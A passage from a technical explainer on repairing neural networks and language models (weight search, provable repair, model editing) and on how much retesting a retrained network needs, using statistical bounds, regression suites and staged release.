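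Averaging the scores of 16 networks did better on the first test, with only 1.70% negative flips between two such ensembles and no rise in the error rate. But every prediction takes 16 times the computation, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

### Searching for the responsible weights

Other methods leave most of the weights as they are. *Arachne* (2019) borrows from tools that repair ordinary programs by generating many candidate patches and testing each one. It works in two stages:

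1. It looks for weights that are likely to be responsible for the failures. For each weight leading into the last layer, it computes how strongly the loss on the failing images depends on the weight and how much the weight contributes to the output. It keeps those that rank highest on the two measures together.
2. It searches for better values with particle swarm optimisation. A population of candidate settings moves through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best setting it has found itself and the best that any of them has found.

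The search scores each candidate by a fitness function:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of failing images that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number that stay correct in a sample of images the old network got right. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the failing images and the sampled images, respectively. The second term discourages regressions, but only on the sampled images.

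*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) argues that Arachne chooses weights badly because it looks only at the failures at that stage. The paper's tool, NeuRecover, also uses the history of training. It compares the finished network with a copy saved one pass through the data earlier, and finds images whose classification went from right to wrong ("regressed") or from wrong to right ("improved"). It selects weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the regressed images, excluding any that strongly affect the improved ones. It then searches for new values much as Arachne does, but checks for damage on the correctly classified images with the highest loss, which probably lie closest to the decision boundary.

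In one test, the researchers tried to stop a CIFAR-10 classifier from mistaking cats for dogs, which it did about 339 times in 10,000 test images. The counts below are calculated from their published rates, averaged over several splits of the data.

| Method | Cats corrected | Correct images broken | Change in total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +33 |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −100 |
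| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +123 |

All three methods broke more images than they corrected cats. NeuRecover and retraining still raised accuracy because they also happened to correct other failures. NeuRecover broke by far the fewest images, but it left 95% of the target failures uncorrected. It broke about 2.5 images per corrected cat, compared with 2.7 for Arachne, so it broke fewer images than Arachne almost entirely because it corrected fewer cats.

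When a fix to any failure counted, retraining fixed a larger share of failures than NeuRecover and ended with higher accuracy in all nine combinations of network and dataset. NeuRecover introduced errors on a smaller share of the images that had been classified correctly in six of the nine, but it lowered overall accuracy in seven. Tokui and colleagues value the smaller number of changes because engineers may have to examine every failure and argue that it is acceptable. Retraining fixed many failures and introduced many others, even within one class, which they call a shuffling effect. Engineers would therefore have to redo much of that work.

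*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer search method that relies on more than gradients to find the weights to adjust. It estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to a bad output, then adjusts the suspicious ones together. The researchers report that accuracy typically fell by less than 2%, but they tested the method on hidden triggers planted by an attacker, adversarial images and unfairness, not on ordinary missed objects. To find a hidden trigger's neurons, the method compares the faulty network with a clean one, which engineers trying to fix a missed stop sign do not have.

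### Repairs with a guarantee

A search for a repair can fail to correct the known failure. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Sotoudeh and Thakur, presents a method that removes that uncertainty. It uses two copies of the network, one that determines which neurons are active and one that computes the values. If engineers change a single layer in the second copy, the same neurons stay active, so the output depends linearly on the changed weights. Each requirement on the output for an image then becomes a linear inequality, and standard software can find the smallest change that satisfies them all.

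For example, the toy sign detector from earlier had weights 2 and −3 and missed a sign with a₁ = a₂ = 1. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the weights, detecting the sign requires d₁ + d₂ > 1. Still rejecting the advertising poster, with a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 1, requires 0.8d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1.4. Raising only the first weight by 1.1 satisfies both. But the software guarantees the right answer only for images that engineers have put on the list, so it might not protect the poster if they left it out.

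Accuracy fell little in the paper's own experiments, but it fell more in Fu and Li's. They applied provable repair to 100 failures of a handwritten-digit classifier that had 98.0% accuracy on 10,000 test images. The repair corrected all 100, but accuracy fell to 96.1%, so the repaired classifier must have got wrong at least about 290 images that it had previously got right.

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, tries to limit the change to the neighbourhood of the failure. It uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, within each of which the same neurons are active and the network is a simple linear function. Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

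y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The output should lie between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. REASSURE repairs it in three steps:

1. It finds the region that contains the failure. Here this is where both neurons are active, and the network simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.
2. It computes the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the whole region meet the requirement. Here p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7.
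3. It builds a support network g(x) that equals 1 inside the region and drops quickly to 0 outside it, and uses this to switch the correction on and off.

Without the third step, the correction would also change the output at (0.2, 0.9) from 1.0 to 0.45, although nothing was wrong there. The finished patch, which REASSURE adds to the original network, is

h(x) = max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

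K is at least as large as the absolute value of p(x) for any input. Where g is 1, K cancels out and the patch equals p(x). Where g is 0, both terms are zero, so the network behaves as before.

Fu and Li prove that the method can always repair a given failure and that the repair covers the entire region containing it. Regions that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs. If the support network's output drops steeply enough, neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it. A later patch cannot undo an earlier one.

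These guarantees cover regions of input values, which need not match what a person would call similar inputs. The digit classifier's test results suggest that the regions can be narrow. After REASSURE patched 10, 20, 50 and 100 failing test images, accuracy was 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The patched images account for all of each gain, to within rounding, so there is no sign that the patches helped with any other image. Retraining on 50 failures raised accuracy to 98.7%, a net gain of about 20 images beyond those 50.

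It is more useful when engineers can write the requirement in numbers. Fu and Li repaired a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The network broke the rule "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, turn strongly right" in 87 regions. REASSURE fixed all of them and broke none of 79 correct regions on the opposite side, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. Provable repair also fixed all 87 but lowered accuracy to 85.6%. In three smaller repairs of the same network, provable repair broke 4% to 8% of the correct regions.

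For a large image classifier, the calculation takes too much computing power at the pixel level, so Fu and Li place the patch at an inner layer. The guarantee about distant images then no longer holds, because two very different photographs may produce similar values at that layer. After they patched a modified AlexNet to repair 50 images, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. Ordinary retraining corrected only 96% of the 50 images but left accuracy at 82.1%.

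Engineers can also seek a proof that an edit preserved particular behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) defines a claim as a statement that one output of a small ReLU network is positive for every input within stated ranges, or for none of them. A solver can check such claims after an edit. The certificate covers only inputs within those ranges and, like the proofs described earlier, assumes exact arithmetic.

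### Editing facts in language models

Developers of language models face a similar task when a model has learned a fact that is wrong or out of date. Model editing changes the stored fact directly instead of retraining. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject of the fact, into a value v. To store a new value v* for the key k*, the simplest edit is

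W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ, with uᵀk* = 1

The edited layer returns exactly v* for k*. For any other key k, its output changes by (v* − Wk*) · uᵀk. As with a training step, this side effect depends on an overlap, in this case between u and k. If each key is a vector of d numbers, u can have zero overlap with at most d − 1 linearly independent keys, so no edit of this kind leaves the output for every other possible key unchanged.

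Even single edits can have large side effects. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ROME raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions whose answers follow from an edited fact from 7.1 to 17.4, but lowered its score on unrelated questions from 56.7 to 23.4.

The damage accumulates over many edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that after only 2,000 successive edits, both MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, failed both to make the edits and to preserve general language ability. AlphaEdit held up better than MEMIT because it accounts for earlier edits. Applying all the edits at once preserves more of the model's abilities than making them one at a time, but developers rarely know all the corrections they will need. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes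 an editor whose performance dropped to nearly zero after ten edits. Its developers had trained it on the original model's weights, and each edit moved the model further from those weights.

A standard test of an edit may miss damage to the model's other abilities. It checks whether the fact changed, whether the model answers reworded questions correctly, and whether a few unrelated answers stayed the same. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. With three of the five, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. The edits still succeeded every time, and the check on unrelated answers showed no problem.

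Even a broad exam can miss side effects of a repair, including ones that few developers would think to test for. In Anand's mildest case, a Qwen model's exam score was the same to four decimal places before and after the edits. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted its remembered answers on unedited facts, and measured how strongly it preferred the passage or the remembered answer. The spread of these preferences had shrunk by 36%, so the model distinguished less between passages it should believe and passages it should not.

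Newer editing methods preserve more of a model's general ability. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of this ability to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. The paper reports that its method, REVIVE, substantially preserved general abilities over as many as 20,000 edits by keeping edits away from those directions. General benchmarks did not detect the side effect Anand found, so this result does not establish whether REVIVE also prevents side effects of that kind.

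Some developers accept an edit only if it passes a comparison with the old model. *Kolpona* (2026) changes single neurons in a language model that writes hardware designs. It keeps an edit if the targeted kind of failure disappears, no new kind appears, and the edited model newly solves more tasks than it newly fails. This rule still allows the edited model to fail some tasks that the old one solved, and it is unreliable on small samples. If the two models differ on ten tasks and the edited one solves seven of them, a useless edit would do at least that well by chance 17% of the time. According to the paper, its comparisons, on 128 to 512 tasks, detect only large effects.

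### Sixteen methods on the same networks

People who develop repair methods usually test them on networks they chose themselves, and sometimes on the same images they used for the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, compares 16 methods using the same tests. It uses five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer one for ImageNet, and keeps the images for repair separate from those for testing. Six of the methods, including HUDD, retrain the whole model. Two, including REASSURE, work on particular layers, and eight, including Arachne and NeuRecover, work on particular neurons.

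The table gives the averages. Its last column is an illustration that applies the repair and flip rates to a network that gets 1,378 of 10,000 images wrong, as the study's CIFAR-10 classifier would.

| What the method changes | Relative change in accuracy | Failures corrected | Negative flip rate | Images fixed / broken in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% | 204 / 194 |
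| Layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% | 83 / 94 |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% | 101 / 172 |

The whole-model methods caused the most new errors but corrected so many images that accuracy rose slightly. The neuron-level methods caused nearly as many new errors and corrected half as many images. The layer-level methods caused the fewest new errors, but their average comes from only six runs because REASSURE worked on just two of the five networks and the other method on four.

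The accuracy figures also make the whole-model methods look better than they were, because the averages appear to leave out five of these methods' 30 runs, each of which lowered accuracy by more than 10%. If each had lost exactly 10%, including them would change the whole-model average from +0.17% to about −1.5%, the worst of the three. Leaving them out is defensible, since an engineer would notice such a large drop and discard the network, but the average then covers only repairs that did not go badly wrong.

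Individual methods varied widely in how much they changed. One that changes the training objective fixed 36% of failures but introduced new ones on 12% of all test images. Another, which mutates neurons, neither fixed nor introduced any failures on four of the networks. Only 11 of the 63 usable combinations of method and network fixed more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods. NeuRecover had a higher negative flip rate than Arachne on all three networks where both ran, the opposite of what NeuRecover's inventors had found.

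Besides turning some correct answers into wrong ones, the repairs affected robustness and fairness, and no method did best on every measure. HUDD made the networks easier to fool with adversarial images in every test, whereas two other whole-model methods made the digit classifier much harder to fool. On a dataset of faces, a layer-level method widened the gap in error rates between racial groups by 44%, while a neuron-level method narrowed it by 34%.

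Most methods also worked worse on larger networks. One method corrected over 70% of the digit classifier's failures but less than 3% of a 69-layer network's, and it ruined the ImageNet classifier. Arachne corrected only 0.34% of the ImageNet classifier's failures. The study tested only image classification, so it gives no direct evidence about pedestrian detectors, which must also locate objects, or about language models.

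### Why smaller edits were not safer

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how many answers change. A neuron near the output may contribute to nearly every decision, so changing it alone can affect more images than small changes spread across the network. A method limited to a few weights also has to change each one more to correct the same failure. You et al. suggest that editing individual neurons disrupts how they work together, whereas retraining lets the rest of the network adapt.

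Studies in which language models rewrite the weights of small networks support the same conclusion. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), changing 142 parameters removed a flaw about as well as changing 10,122. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) provides the best evidence that a very small repair can leave correct decisions intact. A language model removed all 16 flaws it had found, usually by changing about three parameters, and 14 of the repairs broke none of about 420,000 correct decisions. But the researchers had planted the flaws in small networks and could calculate the right decision for every request. A script given the identity of the broken rule also fixed every network, but it damaged correct decisions in 6 of the 18.

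In another clinical network, repair was less successful. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a network of 209 parameters that underestimated the risk for one group of patients. A language model tried three times to identify the group and chose the wrong one each time. When told which group it was, the model could remove most of the error, but predictions for other patients also shifted slightly.

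### Leaving the network alone

Engineers can avoid all of these side effects inside the network by leaving it unchanged and correcting the failure outside it, with a rule that overrides the output, a filter that rejects certain inputs or a limit on where the system may operate. If the car misses a stop sign at a known junction, a rule can make it stop there whatever the camera network outputs. Earlier tests of the network remain valid because its weights stay the same. Reviewers can also read the rule and see exactly when it applies, which they cannot do with a REASSURE patch defined by thousands of pixel values.

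Like the restrictions described earlier, such corrections work only if something outside the network can recognise the dangerous condition. Engineers would need another detector to recognise an unfamiliar stop sign anywhere on the road, and that detector would probably be another neural network with failures of its own.

A filter's false alarms can also outnumber the failures it prevents. Suppose a condition occurs in 1% of images, and a filter recognises 90% of these cases but also reacts to 2% of all other images. It then intervenes in 2.88% of images, and more than two-thirds of those interventions are unnecessary. If each intervention makes the car brake hard, the filter prevents missed signs but exposes passengers to rear-end collisions.

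The original network can serve as a safeguard. You et al. combined its answers with the repaired network's, by voting or by comparing how certain each was. In the example they analyse, this reduced negative flips and the losses of robustness and fairness while keeping accuracy fairly high. But the original network also influences the result on the failure the repair was meant to fix. If it gives the missed stop sign a probability of 0.1 and the repaired network gives it 0.8, the average is 0.45 and the car misses the sign again.

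In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) use the old model only to choose among several complete answers generated by the new one. They tested this on systems that analyse the grammar of sentences or turn spoken requests into commands. It reduced regressions more than distillation or ensembles did in all the updates they tested, and sometimes also improved accuracy. Developers have to keep running the old model, and the task must be one where the new model can generate several good answers.

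Every correction made outside the network still changes the system around it. The rule for the junction will keep stopping the car there after the city removes the sign. Two rules can also conflict, as when one requires the car to stop at the junction and another requires it to keep clear for an ambulance. With twenty rules, engineers may have to check 190 pairs for conflicts. When they eventually retrain the network, rules written for the old network's failures may override correct answers from the new one.

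## How much must be tested again after retraining?

Programmers can often avoid rerunning every test after a change by using change-impact analysis, which follows dependencies through the code to find everything the change could affect. Suppose they had lowered the A320's wheel-speed threshold from 72 to 60 knots. In the simplified logic described earlier, only the spoilers depend on wheel speed. The programmers would rerun the tests for the spoilers and for any code that uses the spoilers' state, but could skip the thrust reverser tests.

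The same reasoning reduces the work of measuring reliability. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* treats a program as a set of execution paths, and calculates its reliability from theirs:

R = Σ P(path) · R(path)

If a new component affects only a path used in 10% of runs, the measurements for the other 90% still hold, and engineers need to measure only that path.

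Because a neural network's outputs share the same weights, a diagram of its dependencies would connect almost every weight to every output. Engineers who used the diagram to choose which tests to rerun after retraining would conclude that they have to rerun all of them.

Rerunning the network on stored images is usually practical, since a million images take less than three hours at 100 images a second. Tests on a track or a public road take far more time and money. The stored images may also not include the cases that the network started getting wrong after retraining, so engineers need to know how much they can conclude when it passes.

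### What a clean result proves

If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers who see no failures in n tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.03%. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.047%.

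| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| 1 in 1 million images | about 3 million images |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | about 275 million miles |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

Ordinary testing can demonstrate the first rate. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, this was the rate required of the computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

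Engineers can apply the same rule to a retrained network's conditional negative flip rate. If the new network makes no errors on 10,000 images that the old one got right, it could still fail on up to 0.03% of the inputs that the old one handled. If the fleet passes a million pedestrians a day whom the old network would have detected, the new one could miss up to 300 of them.

To find negative flips, engineers can run both networks on unlabelled images and label only those on which the networks disagree, since a flip can occur only there. If the networks disagree on 0.5% of three million images, people need to label 15,000. If none of these is a negative flip, the upper bound on the rate of negative flips is about one per million images.

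The rule holds only if the images are a random sample of what the cars will encounter and the tests are independent. Video frames are not independent, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Ten thousand frames from 100 drives may provide evidence closer to that of 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes a similar point about a vehicle's safety monitor, whose successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

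### Rates too low to test

Most developers cannot do the amount of testing in the last two rows of the table. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by statistical testing. Aircraft engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected testing two separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because experiments cannot show that such programs fail independently at rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

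A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers in the United States were in 2013. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving without a break for 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour. At that rate, a company that retrains its network every few months would never finish testing one version before it released the next.

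### How much the old version's record counts

One answer is that a system's operating record from before retraining does not count. IEC 61508, a standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report this rule in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* and think it may be too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but they say this is rare, so the old record is still relevant. For learned components, however, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes data from earlier versions as probably unusable because the models lack explainability.

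Salako and his colleagues have developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Engineers can rarely justify a complete distribution. In the conservative method, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system.

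Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to the RAND problem. Let p be the human fatality rate per mile, and let ε be a target 100 times lower. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their car meets the target, perhaps because a simple, well-verified safety system backs up the network. In the worst case, the car either only just meets the target (90%) or is slightly less safe than a human driver (10%). After n miles without a fatality, the odds that it is safe enough are about

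9 · e^((p − ε)n)

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. Engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million miles.

Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the company retrains it to produce version B. How far B must drive depends on how confident the engineers are that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles B must drive |
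|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, B needs far more miles than A did, because the engineers had 90% confidence in A's design before testing, but the calculation uses no such direct belief about B. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the result with an assessment of B from scratch.

A longer clean record for A can even increase the testing that B needs. If the engineers allow a 1% chance that B is worse, the worst case includes the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B is not safe enough. Each clean mile A drives makes it more likely that A is nearly perfect, so this possibility eventually has the largest effect on how much testing B needs.

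The engineers therefore need a good reason for their confidence in B. For a system with known defects removed, Salako and colleagues would cap this confidence according to how often similar fixes have made things worse. A company with 20 earlier retrainings, none of which reduced safety, could not claim 99% confidence on that basis. By the same statistics, up to about 14% of its retrainings could be harmful, and it would need about 300 retrainings without a reduction in safety to lower this figure to 1%. Engineers have a stronger case for confidence when they leave the network unchanged and add an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too.

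Engineers cannot use A's estimated reliability for B, even if they are certain that B is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using A's distribution of possible failure rates as the starting point for B gives results that are too optimistic. Suppose, for example, there is a 90% chance that A never fails and a 10% chance that it fails on one input in 10. If B had the same distribution, passing 100 tests would almost rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of about 3 in 10 million. But suppose B is just as good as A in the good case and ten times better in the bad case, where it fails on one input in 100. Its faults are then harder to detect, so even in the bad case it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, and its expected failure rate after passing is about 4 in 10,000.

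Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also apply the method to a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, 1,000 winter ones raise the confidence that the car meets its target from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Retraining changes the system itself, so engineers have less reason to expect the old evidence to still apply.

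### A frozen regression suite

The simplest practical method is a regression suite, a fixed collection of inputs that every new version must handle. A carmaker's suite might contain every failure it has ever fixed, along with the scenes on which its safety case depends. The suite reliably detects when an old failure returns or when a new version stops handling a scene that engineers knew was important, but it cannot detect a new failure on electric scooters if none of its inputs contain one.

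Developers of software that uses language models do the same with "golden query sets", fixed questions with known good answers. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the model's provider can release a new version that behaves differently even if nobody has changed the product's own code. If a hospital's assistant passed the tests in March and the provider then updated the model, the hospital cannot rely on that result in June.

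A test suite also becomes less informative with use. Suppose it has 1,000 images, and engineers retrain 20 candidate networks that each fail on 0.3% of inputs. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the engineers will be tempted to release it. They can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 attempts, which doubles the number of tests they need from about 3/p to 6/p, where p is the failure rate they want to rule out. But this works only if they learn nothing except whether each candidate passed. If they look at the failed images and add them to the training data, the suite no longer measures how the network handles images it has not seen. Engineers therefore need a separate set of images that they use only for the final test and replace regularly.

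Reusing a test may do less damage in practice than this suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested classifiers on a new set of images, built by the same process as the original test set, which developers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. The paper concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that developers had not simply tuned their classifiers to the old test. This result is less reassuring for a carmaker that trains on the tests its system failed.

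### Comparing the two versions on the same images

McNemar's test uses the fact that both versions have answered the same questions. It ignores the images that both got right or both got wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, each remaining image is as likely to be a positive flip as a negative one, like a coin toss. With b negative and c positive flips, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

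A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose retraining fixes 30 of 10,000 images and breaks 10, which raises accuracy from 98.0% to 98.2%. The statistic is 400/40 = 10, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers who compared the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images would miss it, because the difference is about as large as its standard error.

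The test shows which version is more accurate, but not whether the new version is safe. The attack detector described earlier would pass easily because retraining fixed about 3,000 errors, even though it introduced 784 new ones. A nonsignificant result is also not enough reason to dismiss a group of new failures. Suppose that, in a set of images of wheelchair users, retraining made the network miss eight people it had previously detected and detect two it had previously missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 11% of the time, but eight newly missed people are still a good reason to examine the images and collect more.

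### Tests by subgroup

Testing each group separately can find new failures that an average hides. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports interviews with four researchers. One had a model that was especially poor at identifying names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnicity, so the researcher found more data with such names and retrained the model. After a repair like this, engineers should retest all the other groups of names as well as the one they meant to help.

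The 3/n rule applies to each group separately, so testing them all takes many images. If 50 of 10,000 test images show wheelchair users and the new network gets all 50 right, it could still miss up to about 6% of them. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 images per group, or 600,000 for the 200 combinations of ten kinds of pedestrian, five kinds of weather and four kinds of light. Engineers also have to think of the groups beforehand. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative, developed for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, that divides the possible images by analysing the network's layers and then uses statistical tests to estimate the remaining error. Because the divisions depend on the trained network, engineers would have to work them out again after retraining.

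Engineers can also reduce testing by making difficult cases more common in the test than on the road. Salako and colleagues show that the failure rate in such a stress test is at least as high as the rate on the road, provided that the cases engineers made more common are the harder ones. Retraining can break this condition. Suppose half the test images for a gaze detector show extreme head angles, compared with 1% on the road. The old detector fails on 20% of the extreme angles and 1% of the others, so the test gives a failure rate of 10.5%, safely above the 1.2% on the road. The retrained detector fails on 2% of the extreme angles and 3% of the others, so the test gives 2.5%, which understates the road rate of almost 3%.

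### Searching for new failures

Engineers can also search for flips directly. *Regression Fuzzing for Deep Learning Systems* (2023) presents DRFuzz, a tool that repeatedly alters existing test inputs, for example by rotating them or changing their brightness. It favours changes that widen the difference between the two versions' predictions, and keeps inputs that the old version classifies correctly and the new one does not. A separate trained network discards images that look unrealistic.

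DRFuzz changes stored images to find new failures close to them, such as a pedestrian whom the retrained network misses only in slightly dimmer light. It cannot turn a cyclist into a scooter rider unless one of its changes does that. Engineers cannot use the number of failures it finds to estimate the failure rate, because it searches for failures instead of sampling what the car will encounter. For the same reason, the 3/n rule does not apply if it finds none.

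A simulator can create new scenes, but its results may not be repeatable. The TIGARS project tested the software of a self-driving golf cart in a simulator called ViViD. Bloomfield and colleagues report that it processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so the delay grew during a run. The timing also varied from one test to the next. When engineers rerun a scenario after retraining, a different result may therefore come from the simulator rather than the network. They can measure the simulator's variation by repeating each scenario several times with the old network, but this multiplies the number of runs. If the old network passes 18 of 20 repetitions and the new one passes 15, the difference could easily be chance.

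Engineers on the same project found failures that had not appeared in the simulator. In a laboratory, they placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the golf cart, and the detector often classified the whole panel as a bed. They suspected that the blank white space around the picture caused the error.

### Proofs about two versions

A proof about a network no longer applies once the network's weights change. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced differential verification, which compares two networks directly to try to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a given amount for every input in a region.

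The toy network from the section on verification shows the advantage. It adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Suppose retraining multiplies the first term by 1.1. A fast method that bounds each network separately gives an output range of 0 to 2 for the old network and 0 to 2.1 for the new one, which shows only that the outputs differ by at most 2.1. A method that tracks the difference through the layers gives a bound of 0.1, because only the first term has changed. If the old score was more than 0.1 from the decision boundary throughout the region, retraining cannot have changed any answer there.

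Incremental verification reuses the old proof. To show that the old network's sum never exceeds 1.5, the verifier had to split the region at x = 0. It can start with the same split for the new network, where the sum is at most 1.1 on one side and 1 on the other. The verifier then doesn't have to search for a useful split, which takes much of the time in a large network.

Both methods work best when the two networks are nearly the same, as after rounding the weights to fewer digits. Extensive retraining can change the weights so much that the bounds become loose and the old splits no longer help. Even a successful proof rules out flips only in the regions engineers chose. It also cannot show that the shared answer is right, since both versions could miss the stop sign.

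### Shadow running, staged release and fallback

In shadow running, the new network receives the same live images as the old one but does not control the car. This tests the new network on scenes that nobody thought to include in a test set, and engineers can examine every case where the two networks' outputs differ. But shadow running can't reveal rare failures quickly. If the new version makes a dangerous mistake once in 10 million kilometres and the fleet drives two million kilometres a week, engineers need 15 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

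The records also do not show directly what the car would have done under the new network's control. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar difficulty with safety monitors. If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to tell whether it was necessary. In shadow running, when the old network brakes for a pedestrian whom the new one missed, analysts would have to use simulation to judge whether the new one would have detected the pedestrian in time.

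They also show that the records must be detailed. If a log lists each failure but not whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm, assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to use it cautiously. In their example, engineers analyse one combination of conditions at a time, such as a dry day in a city, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2.

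In a staged release, a few cars use the new version first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to limit the risk at each stage and use the safe operation so far to justify the next. Suppose a fleet drives two million kilometres a week and the new version causes one dangerous event per million kilometres. The company can expect two such events a week if the whole fleet uses the new version, but only one in about 50 weeks if 1% of the fleet does. However, those cars drive only 20,000 kilometres a week, so they would need 150 weeks to cover the three million kilometres without a dangerous event that would rule out such a rate. The company must therefore enlarge the release before it has this evidence. A release that starts in summer also cannot reveal failures on snow.

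A staged release limits harm only if the company can notice a problem and reverse the update. Rolling back to the old network, as OpenAI did when it returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, restores its known failures as well as its strengths. Engineers must also restore everything they changed to fit the new version, such as the tracker's score threshold.

Fallback can apply to a single input instead of the whole fleet. A company can send requests that look risky to the old model, as Sheng and Lu tried with language models, but this misses new failures on requests that do not look risky. In the car architecture that Salako and Muhammad describe, a checker examines the main system's plan and can switch to a simpler system that brings the car to a state of minimal risk. This can prevent harm from a failure that no test found, if the checker detects the danger. As with any safety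 monitor, engineers have to measure how often it does so for each new version.

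## What do safety standards and regulators require when a model changes?

The test results in a safety case describe the version of the network that engineers tested, so standards bodies and regulators need rules for when a change requires engineers to reassess the safety case. Many of these rules depend on the change's effects. Engineers can learn the effects of retraining only by testing the new network, so they may have to do much of the reassessment before they know whether the rules require it.

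### Road vehicles

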